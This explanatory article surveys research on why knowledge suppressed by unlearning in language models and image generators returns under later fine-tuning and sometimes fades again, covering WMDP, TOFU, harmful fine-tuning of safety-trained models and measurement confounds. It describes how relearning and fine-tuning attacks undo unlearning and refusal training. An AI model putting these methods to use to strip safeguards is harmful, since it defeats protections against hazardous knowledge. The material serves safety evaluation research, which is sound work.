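# Why suppressed knowledge can return and then fade as fine-tuning continues

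## What does it mean for a model to recover suppressed knowledge?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers mostly use it to add something, such as a style of answering or a specialist skill, but they can also use it for machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. That knowledge might be personal data that someone has a legal right to withdraw, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone build a weapon.

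Unlearning often fails to last. Answers that had disappeared can return when someone fine-tunes the model again, sometimes for only a few dozen steps. In some experiments, this recovery peaks and then declines as fine-tuning continues.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, which starts from a model trained on some dataset. The forget set is the part of that dataset whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is everything else. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, so in practice developers fine-tune the existing model and hope to get close to that result. Researchers then usually check that accuracy has dropped on the forget set and held steady elsewhere.

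### Suppression and erasure

A model can score low on the forget set whether the knowledge has been suppressed or erased. Suppressed knowledge no longer shows in the model's outputs, but the weights still hold information that makes it easy to restore. If the knowledge has been erased, no such information remains, and relearning it is no faster than learning it for the first time. The reduction in training when traces do remain is called savings. Relearning here means any fine-tuning after suppression that brings the suppressed knowledge back, whether intentionally or by accident.

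*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) formally defines erasure, using the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. If an unlearning procedure U removes the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Writing Y for the answer and θ for the weights before unlearning, the condition is that the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) = 0, which means that having the unlearned weights would not help anyone guess Y. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

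Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a real model, so researchers test for erasure by trying to bring the knowledge back. If an attempt succeeds, the information was still there, but a failed attempt doesn't prove erasure because a different one might work. Erasure can also be partial. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between output suppression and true forgetting, where traces inside the model are weaker but not gone. It places most gradient-based methods at the level of output suppression. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would go further and reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is approximately indistinguishable from retraining without the data. Most published methods would then need another name, but the looser usage is well established.

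### How the common methods suppress knowledge

Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent takes similar steps to raise the loss on the forget set. These steps do not shrink once the text has become improbable, so the model can soon start producing gibberish.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, but it scales each step by a weight that shrinks as that probability falls below the original model's. Zhang and colleagues show in theory that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

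Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. At one layer, it pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, fixed random vector, so that later layers can make little use of them. A second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that much of this research depends on. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, and removed the sensitive material itself. On the open model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It lowered the score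 on MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, by only one point. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, recovered the answers only slightly better than chance.

RMU changed only three layers of the network, and Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", even though the result looks much like erasure. They also left later fine-tuning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning last. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because others can fine-tune the model afterwards.

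### What the later training contains

The most direct way to bring knowledge back is to train on the forgotten material itself, known as the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model Yi-6B for one round on the whole forget set after unlearning. For two of their six main methods, accuracy on that set returned to about 77%, against 78.9% originally. Restoring performance also took fewer samples from the forget set than from retained or unrelated data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret in a controlled testbed came back after a single training step. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a newer unlearning method of the same name, reports that its models are also vulnerable to one full pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

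Such results are hard to interpret because the training data contain the answers. A model that scores well after training may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the data. We can't tell which from the speed of improvement unless we know how long a model takes to learn the answers for the first time.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They chose sets of facts in which knowing some would help little in guessing the rest: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from separate MMLU subject groups, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, mostly in Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the questions (four fifths) and tested it on the remaining 157. Any knowledge the model regained on those 157 must already have been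 in its weights.

Retraining restored most of the suppressed knowledge. Models unlearned with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, or with training on deliberately wrong answers all reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for knowledge from pretraining, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent the recovery. On the event dates, RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25% still left accuracy on the material to be forgotten high after retraining.

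The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove them, but for the other two methods recovery stayed below 35%. Accuracy was therefore at most 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model with no exposure to the birthdays reached after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, but they suspect that fine-tuning stores knowledge more superficially than pretraining does. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts overstate how well unlearning methods work.

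In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a similar split on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors that a model also learns by fine-tuning. They trained on questions about some of an author's books and checked whether the title of another book came back. Recovery exceeded 70% after shallow unlearning and became harder as the unlearning went deeper. So invented facts can return too, at least after light suppression.

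The same researchers also recovered suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning on text that contained none of the forgotten answers. They used gradient ascent to suppress Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the hazardous material in WMDP, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs from public articles, such as an explanation of what influenza A is. A second model graded free-form answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after relearning, close to the original model's level. In another experiment, fine-tuning on generic facts about the main characters of the Harry Potter books brought back verbatim passages from one of the novels.

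### What later work has confirmed and changed

The basic finding has held up. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B restored about 27 percentage points of WMDP accuracy after RMU and 30 after an adaptive variant of it. Some other models in that experiment recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so their resistance has little value. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Deeb and Roger's effect in a toy classifier of points in a plane, where retraining on one half of the forgotten data restored 93% of the original performance on the other half. Unlearning the data in stages reduced this transfer. In the same paper, fine-tuning a language model on raw text brought back more than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the format Deeb and Roger had used.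 Their 88% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what was recoverable than as an estimate of it.

Researchers have revised their explanation of which fine-tuning data revive suppressed knowledge. Hu and colleagues thought it depended on how closely the data related to the forgotten material. A toy experiment with lists of names supported them, since English text ending in the right cue word revived a forgotten pair of names every time, while gibberish did so in 9% of cases. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested topic and sentence form separately. They suppressed the names of invented authors, then fine-tuned either on other facts about those authors or on questions of the identical form ("What is the full name of the author born in ...?") about different authors. When the names had been suppressed with 50 steps of gradient ascent, facts about the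 same authors revived none of them, however long the fine-tuning ran, while the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates. In a Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text did about as well as text about the books when every dataset was given the same number of steps and scored at its best step.

Training on unrelated data does not always bring suppressed knowledge back, though. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a secret that returned after one step of direct training stayed hidden through fifty steps of training on other data, and its probability stayed below 0.3%. Yoon and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger for the claim that chemistry questions can undo the unlearning of business knowledge, but Deeb and Roger retrained on subjects that had also been unlearned. Their result shows recovery from part of the forget set, which is weak evidence of what a customer's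 innocent dataset would do.

### Measuring recovery over time

To compare experiments, one needs a scale on which zero means "as suppressed" and one means "as before". Let a(t) be accuracy on the suppressed knowledge after t steps of later fine-tuning. Normalised recovery is

R(t) = (a(t) − a_suppressed) / (a_original − a_suppressed)

Suppose a model answers 70% of the forget-set questions correctly before suppression and 30% after it. At a first checkpoint of later fine-tuning it scores 60%, so R = (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75. At a second checkpoint it scores 45%, so R = (45 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.375. The model has now lost half of what it had regained. The recovery curve plots R against t. If these are the only checkpoints tested, the peak recovery is 0.75 and the endpoint recovery, the value when training stops, is 0.375.

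Deeb and Roger report a plain ratio of accuracies rather than R, and a plain ratio never gets near zero on multiple-choice questions. In the example, the suppressed model would score 30/70, or 43%, before any relearning. If retraining left the original model at 70%, a ratio of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of 61.6% and an R of 0.79, which is still a large recovery but a less striking number.

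Small test sets make R noisy. Deeb and Roger give a margin of error of up to 5.5 points for their accuracies. With a gap of 40 points, that is about 0.14 in R, so a drop of 0.1 could be chance. R also depends on the form of the test. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions, so the same model recovered to quite different degrees on the two tests. A fall in R also does not by itself show that the cause lies in the old knowledge, which is why careful experiments put a retrained reference (a model that never saw the forget set) through the same fine-tuning.

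Recovery curves can take several shapes. The simplest rises to a plateau, and the timing of a test hardly matters once the curve has leveled off. A delayed curve stays near zero before it climbs, so an evaluator who stops too early would pass a model whose suppressed knowledge later returns. In Hu and colleagues' toy experiment with names, a pair that had appeared three times per training example came back in 1% of cases after 7 steps of relearning, 1% after 12, and 23% after 17.

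In a collapse followed by return, performance drops steeply, often on retained knowledge as well, and further training then restores it. Xu and colleagues saw this after a long series of unlearning requests. With moderate settings, gradient ascent severely reduced performance on both forgotten and retained knowledge, and relearning restored both. The later fine-tuning can also cause the drop, in which case R falls below zero before it rises.

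A peaked curve rises and then falls as training continues. Deeb and Roger measured accuracy after each of six epochs and reported the highest value, which is a sensible way to find hidden knowledge but doesn't show whether accuracy later declined. Hu and colleagues varied the length of relearning. On TOFU, the recovery rate for the missing book titles dropped once relearning ran past 40 steps, at every depth of unlearning they tried.

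## Has recovery been seen to peak and then fall?

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive record of what continued fine-tuning does to a deliberate safeguard. It studies safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so its experiments track the return of a behaviour rather than a set of facts. Papers that propose defences against malicious fine-tuning usually test them against an attack of fixed length, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep training for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences would survive longer training.

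### Seventy-two runs against safety training

They built six defences on each of four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Zephyr, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Four of the defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) disturbs the weights and puts more emphasis on the safety examples the model handles worst. Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalises the progress that step makes. The fourth adapts an unlearning method so that its effect survives small changes to the weights. The other two, CTRAP and SDD, aim to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, which would leave an attacker with nothing useful.

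Zloczower and colleagues then fine-tuned every defended model, along with the undefended originals, on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the runs at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). Testing six defences on four models at three rates made 72 defended runs.

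They tested each run at 21 checkpoints. To measure harmfulness, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts from outside the training data. A second model, trained as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking. To measure capability, they averaged the model's accuracy on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, using 600 questions in total.

All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defences no longer made any real difference. At the same rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model also became more capable. The main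 exception was Zephyr defended with VAA, whose harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. That model was also much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

One run clearly peaked. With VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell by a third to 0.241. Capability meanwhile fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The drop in harmfulness is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, because each score is based on 1,000 prompts and has a standard error below 0.02. But each run used a single random seed, so we don't know whether a repeat would peak in the same way. The collapse is also odd because VAA isn't designed to ruin the model. CTRAP is designed to do so, but on Zephyr at the same learning rate, harmfulness under CTRAP rose from 0.028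 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

Zloczower and colleagues don't report how many of the other 71 runs peaked and then fell. They plot every curve and note that harmfulness need not rise steadily, but they state both a peak and a lower endpoint only for the VAA run on Qwen3. The count can't be inferred from their headline result, because a run can fall far from its peak and still finish above its starting point.

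The timing of the checkpoints also makes late peaks hard to see. Fifteen of the 21 fall within the first tenth of training, while the learning rate is still warming up. Only six cover the remaining 3,000 steps, and more than 1,000 steps separate the last two. The learning rate also shrinks towards the end of the run, so a curve that looks level at step 3,375 might have kept changing if the learning rate had stayed high.

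### Language models that had unlearned facts

For unlearned facts, the best evidence of a peak is still the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues. They used 30 steps of gradient ascent to suppress what a small model, Phi-1.5, knew about ten invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on data that named one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others. The model recovered 40% of the missing titles after 30 steps of fine-tuning, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. As a control, they gave the same fine-tuning to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about these authors. It scored 0% at all three points, so the recovered titles must have come from information still in the first model's weights.

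The test included only ten authors, though, so a fall from 40% to 20% is a difference of about two authors. The drop appeared at every depth of unlearning, which makes a fluke less likely, but Hu and colleagues used the same ten authors each time, so the results are not independent.

In one of their examples, the model had to name another book by the author of "Promise by the Seine". After 15 steps it produced nonsense, and after 30 steps it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". After 48 steps it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", an invented title modelled on the one in the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If they are right, the model may still have held the correct title in its weights at step 48 and lost only the tendency to produce it.

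They give a similar example from Harry Potter. After suppressing a Llama-2-7B model's knowledge of the series, they fine-tuned it on one of the books, with every sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger removed. They then asked it which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After 400 steps the model correctly answered Hermione Granger, but after 1,600 steps it answered Dolores Umbridge. This example illustrates a fall, but a single question can't measure how much of the recovered knowledge was lost.

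Other experiments found only a rise. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measured accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions during 100 steps of fine-tuning on material from the same domain. In Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent had cut accuracy from 64.8% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 61.0% by step 25 and 64.5% at step 100 (normalised recovery of 0.85 and 0.99). In Hu and colleagues' toy experiment with lists of names, recovery was also still rising at the last checkpoint. A pair of names that had appeared seven times per training example came back in 8% of cases after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. A later fall remains possible because both experiments were short. The runs in *A Few Steps Further* lasted more than thirty times as long as the 100-step experiment.

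The choice of training data also matters. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots relearning curves for Llama 2 models that had unlearned part of TOFU, and finds rapid recovery whether the unlearning used gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to say it doesn't know. The fine-tuning used the forget set itself, so each further pass trains the model on the answers again, and there is little reason to expect recovery to fall.

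A recovery curve can also stay almost flat. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) took 24 measurements over 891 updates while a Llama-3.2-3B model learned an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The paper introduces a method that simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning, and a model trained with it regained almost none of the forgotten TOFU material while learning the new task well. However, the model with the flattest recovery curve learned the new task worst. A model that barely changes during fine-tuning has little chance to recover anything, so a flat curve is good evidence of resistance only if the model was learning something else.

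### Erased concepts in image generators

Similar experiments exist for text-to-image diffusion models, which produce a picture from a written prompt by gradually removing noise. Developers sometimes train these models to stop drawing a particular person, object or artistic style, which is called concept erasure. It is easy to see when an erased concept returns, because the test is whether a classifier recognises it in new pictures.

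Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with seven different methods, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on pictures of ten other celebrities. With one method, ESD, a detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of portraits before the fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. With EraseDiff the figure rose from 0% to 69%, and with UCE it stayed below 1%. The outcome also depended on what was erased. With MACE, celebrities returned in 39% of portraits, but three kinds of object erased with the same method hardly appeared either before or after fine-tuning.

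Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tried to restore erased concepts by fine-tuning for 500 steps on a training set of 33 made from six images of the concept. After ESD had erased parachutes, fine-tuning raised the share of prompts that produced a recognisable parachute from 6% to 82%. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, the share rose only from 2% to 6%. Their "knowledge recovery score", which has the same formula as normalised recovery, is 0.81 for ESD and 0.04 for AdvUnlearn. They describe the first result as short-term forgetting and the second as long-term. But all the recovery scores come from step 500, so a method that delays the return past that step would look the same as one that prevents it.

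Both studies mostly compare models before and after fine-tuning, although Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried shorter fine-tuning after MACE and found that concepts still returned. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased models on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 images for each, and tested each model before fine-tuning and after the fourth, seventh and tenth concepts. The concepts were ordered from most to least closely related to the erased one. After erasing golf balls, for example, they began with golf clubs and ended with piano keyboards.

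The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* lists results for 47 combinations of erasure method and concept. In 31 of them, the classifier recognised the erased concept at least as often at the end of fine-tuning as at the two earlier checkpoints. In the other 16 the final score was lower than an earlier one, usually by less than 0.10. The four larger drops were these:

| Erasure method and concept | Original model | After erasure | After 4 concepts | After 7 concepts | After 10 concepts |
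|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDiff, Picasso style | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| EDiff, cartoon style | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SalUn, Picasso style | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| SPM, golf ball | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the first row, normalised recovery peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.43. That would be a substantial fall, but it may be noise. George and colleagues used 100 images for each of the two concepts whose test sets they describe. If the Picasso test was the same size, the drop from 0.72 to 0.53 is a little under three standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned comparison, but this is the largest drop among 47 curves, and the other three are closer to two standard errors. The images also came five per prompt, so they carry less information than 100 independent ones would.

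The CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, doesn't confirm the falls either. It did not decline in any of the four cases between the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and the end of fine-tuning, although it is a coarse measure that differs by only a few hundredths between erased and original models. The training images also changed along the way, so even a real fall might be due to the switch to more distant concepts and not to the extra training. George and colleagues describe the general pattern as a gradual increase.

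### Why published results seldom settle the matter

Most papers on unlearning measure recovery to show that a method is weak or strong, and for that purpose they can summarise a whole run in one number. But a single number can hide a fall in recovery. For example, the TOFU curve from Hu and colleagues has three measurements, which fall from 40% to 30% to 20%. A paper could correctly summarise this run by its endpoint (20%), its best checkpoint (40%), the average of its last two measurements (25%) or the time needed to reach 30% recovery (30 steps).

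Studies most commonly measure recovery at the endpoints of fine-tuning. *BLADE* gives scores before and after one pass over the forget set, and the main results of Suriyakumar and Polowczyk take the same form. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* gives one recovery figure for each attacked model. Such a figure can be misleading even about the rise. In one case, after gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B regained 17 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55% in the same fine-tuning. The training had partly repaired a broken model, so we can't tell how much of the 17 points was specific to the suppressed knowledge.

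Deeb and Roger reported the best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. Reporting the time taken to reach a threshold reveals even less. In one set of experiments, George and colleagues fine-tuned on a single concept until the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's, and recorded how many epochs that took. Because training stopped once the concept had returned, these runs could not have shown a later decline.

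Even a full recovery curve may end too early, or have too few points after the peak, to show a fall. An experiment has to continue well past the point where the knowledge returns, and researchers who want to show that unlearning failed have no reason to keep training that long. Published results therefore probably contain fewer peaks than longer runs would produce.

### How common peaks are

Nobody can yet say how often recovery peaks and then falls in language models. Two experiments on deliberate suppression give figures for both a peak and a lower endpoint. One is a single run out of 72 in *A Few Steps Further*, where an unknown number of the other runs may also have peaked. The other is the TOFU test with its ten authors. In image generators, recovery fell by more than 0.10 in 4 of 47 cases (about 9%), though some of these falls are probably noise. Related experiments also show the pattern,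 including leakage from knowledge-graph models, small networks trained in 1996, and language models in which old facts collapse, recover and then erode.

The usual published curve rises, often quickly, and is level or still climbing when the measurements stop. Evaluators should allow for a peak, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the normal course of recovery. A fall in the score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing the suppressed knowledge or behaviour. In the best-documented case, VAA on Qwen3, the model was also losing its ability to answer ordinary questions.

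## When is the fall a damaged model or a faulty measurement?

A recovery curve can fall even if the model isn't losing the old knowledge. Further training may have damaged the whole model, as in the VAA run on Qwen3, where harmfulness and capability fell together. The model may also have overfitted to a small dataset, or begun to answer in a form that the scoring method misreads. Learning rate changes and chance can also alter the curve. Experimenters can check for all of these, mostly by running one more test or one more model.

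### Damage to the whole model

The simplest check is to give the model an unrelated test at every checkpoint. If its general accuracy falls along with its accuracy on the suppressed knowledge, we can learn little from the fall in the suppressed knowledge. We also need this test while accuracy is rising, because a model recovering from general damage will improve on almost everything.

A 2026 experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows why. A researcher fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on the WMDP biosecurity questions and MMLU before and after. The original model answered 73.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly. In the table below, GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data, IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know, and ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning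 survive later fine-tuning.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 0.92 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 0.61 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 0.48 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 0.37 |
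| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 0.14 |

The RMU model regained nearly all its biosecurity knowledge while its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points, so a general repair can't explain the gain. The GradDiff model, by contrast, started at chance on MMLU and gained 29.8 points there, slightly more than it gained on biosecurity. Its normalised recovery is almost the same as that of RMU with ILU, but we can't tell from these scores whether it regained suppressed knowledge as well as general capability.

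A capability test can also miss damage. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its unlearning will last. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the second public TAR model scored 55.0%, against 65.7% for the undefended Llama 3. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, it scored 4.8% against 74.4%, because its output was often nonsense. Multiple-choice tests alone would have made the damage look moderate. Zloczower and colleagues measured capability with four multiple-choice tests, so some of their runs may have damaged the model more than the scores suggest.

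### Comparison with other models under the same training

General tests can also miss damage confined to one subject. Fine-tuning on mathematics might reduce a model's biology knowledge faster than it lowers the average MMLU score. To detect this, researchers can fine-tune the original model, without any unlearning, in the same way and test it on the same questions. If its score falls as much as the unlearned model's, the earlier suppression probably didn't contribute to the fall.

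The retrained reference covers the opposite problem, where later training itself teaches the answers or makes them easier to guess. For language models, Yoon and colleagues say that fine-tuning on harmless data should ideally not bring the target knowledge back in a retrained model. In image classifiers, though, a retrained model can score very well after relearning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports that a network trained without one handwritten digit reached 95.3% accuracy on that digit after only its last layer was refitted on all ten digits. The original network scored 97.5%, and networks treated with three unlearning methods scored between 96.8% and 98.5%. Without the retrained network for comparison, the scores after unlearning would look like proof that those networks had kept the digit.

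A retrained model can even regain more than an unlearned one. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied a relearning attack to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy on the removed class rose to 65.9% in networks retrained without it, but only to 23.7% in networks unlearned with a method called SCRUB. For image generators, the comparison depended on the dataset. In *UNO* (2025), after 50 updates on 20 examples, every unlearned model produced the forgotten class less often than the retrained reference on handwritten digits, but more often on faces. Each result came from a single run.

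Both comparisons can go into the recovery formula. Let o(t) be the original model's accuracy on the suppressed material after t steps of the later fine-tuning, and f(t) that of the retrained reference. Corrected recovery is then

R*(t) = (a(t) − f(t)) / (o(t) − f(t))

In the earlier worked example, accuracy dropped from 60% to 45% between two checkpoints and R fell from 0.75 to 0.375. Suppose the retrained reference stays at 30% throughout, while the original model scores 70% at the first checkpoint and 50% at the second. Corrected recovery is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75 at the first and (45 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.75 at the second, so the peak disappears. The model may still be forgetting the material, but no faster than a model that never went through unlearning. However, the denominator at the second checkpoint is half as large, so the same error in a(t) shifts the corrected result twice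 as far.

Nobody is likely to retrain a large language model just to get f(t), so the full correction is practical mainly for small models and invented facts.

### Overfitting to a small dataset

Long fine-tuning on a small dataset shows the model the same examples repeatedly. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small language models on limited amounts of mathematics, code and instruction data. Beyond a certain number of repetitions, the loss on unseen text from the same source rose. A recovery curve could fall for the same reason, as Hu and colleagues suspected in their TOFU experiment.

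An easy check for overfitting is to hold back some of the fine-tuning data and track the loss on it. If that loss starts rising about when recovery starts falling, overfitting is a likely cause. A more convincing test is to repeat the run for the same number of steps with fresh examples. If recovery no longer falls, repeating examples caused the fall.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, used this control to study ordinary forgetting, without deliberate suppression. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, seeing each about eight times. Another copy saw the same problems equally often but with a new solution each time. After one further epoch of training on everyday instructions, the first copy's score on the test problems fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the second's went from 94.6% to 95.0%. Repeating the same solutions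 therefore caused the drop, although the effect didn't show until the later training.

Sheikh then tested whether the ability was gone. A harsher round of instruction training had brought the first copy down to 59.3%. Sheikh tried to make this model reason for longer, either by adding "Wait" when it stopped early or by forbidding it to end its turn. Neither method recovered half of what it had lost, so by a criterion fixed in advance, the ability was lost. Five updates of reasoning training contradicted that conclusion by closing 98% of the gap to a comparison model that had seen each of its solutions only once. The comparison model barely improved under the same five updates. Any experiment that finds a peaked recovery curve would benefit from a brief round of retraining. If the knowledge comes back much faster than a comparison model learns it under the same retraining, the fall was mostly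 a loss of access.

### Changes in the form of the answer

Many multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its answer, and count the most probable letter as its choice. They don't use the text the model generates. Fine-tuning can change how a model tends to begin its answers, so the score may change even if its knowledge hasn't.

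Qi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in the first public TAR model. It scored about 25% on the WMDP biosecurity questions under the standard procedure. The same weights scored above 45% when the questions were put in the model's usual chat format and the answers were extracted from its free text. TAR's developers later removed biology texts that had contaminated the retain set and released the second version, whose score did not jump this way.

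Large format effects may be uncommon. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy from both written answers and answer probabilities for eight unlearning techniques in three model families. The two measures correlated strongly, so answer format was not masking knowledge in most of these models. The comparison doesn't cover how format changes over hundreds of steps of later fine-tuning, so it is still worth scoring the peak and the endpoint both ways.

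Reading the free text also shows whether the model's reasoning supports the correct letter it chose. The researcher who studied the six unlearned Llama models checked this after a separate intervention that involved no fine-tuning. The researcher calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations. This raised the RMU model's biosecurity accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, but the reasoning supported only 40% of its newly correct answers. For RMU with ILU, it supported 47%. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen answer, failed to support it or made no sense.

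Much of this incoherence predated the intervention. Even on questions that the two models answered correctly both before and after it, the reasoning was sound in only 63% and 60% of cases. These percentages can't be used to discount the RMU model's 69.5% after mathematics training, because that figure came from the other intervention. A smaller check of the fine-tuned models found a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which model had written each answer.

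Letting models answer freely can also hide a difference between them. After Sheikh's harsher instruction training, the models no longer reasoned before answering unless made to. The model trained on repeated solutions was 9.7 points behind the comparison model when both answered freely, and 35.4 points behind when Sheikh made both start by reasoning.

### The learning-rate schedule

Fine-tuning runs usually raise the learning rate during a warm-up, then lower it towards zero. Kotha and Liang found that loss falls much faster while the rate is decreasing than during the rest of training. A bend in a recovery curve may therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule more than the number of steps.

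A poor learning-rate schedule can also damage the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second TAR model at a constant learning rate, with a warm-up of 30 steps or none, the first updates were extremely large and the loss spiked. They suspect that these updates damaged the model. With 100 warm-up steps and then a gradual decay, the spike largely went away and fine-tuning restored the suppressed knowledge much more reliably.

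To rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause, one can repeat the run with a different schedule and check whether the fall stays at the same step. Sheikh did this for the model trained on repeated solutions, which ended at 86.0% with a constant learning rate and 86.2% with warm-up and decay, so the schedule hardly mattered there.

### Noise and the highest checkpoint

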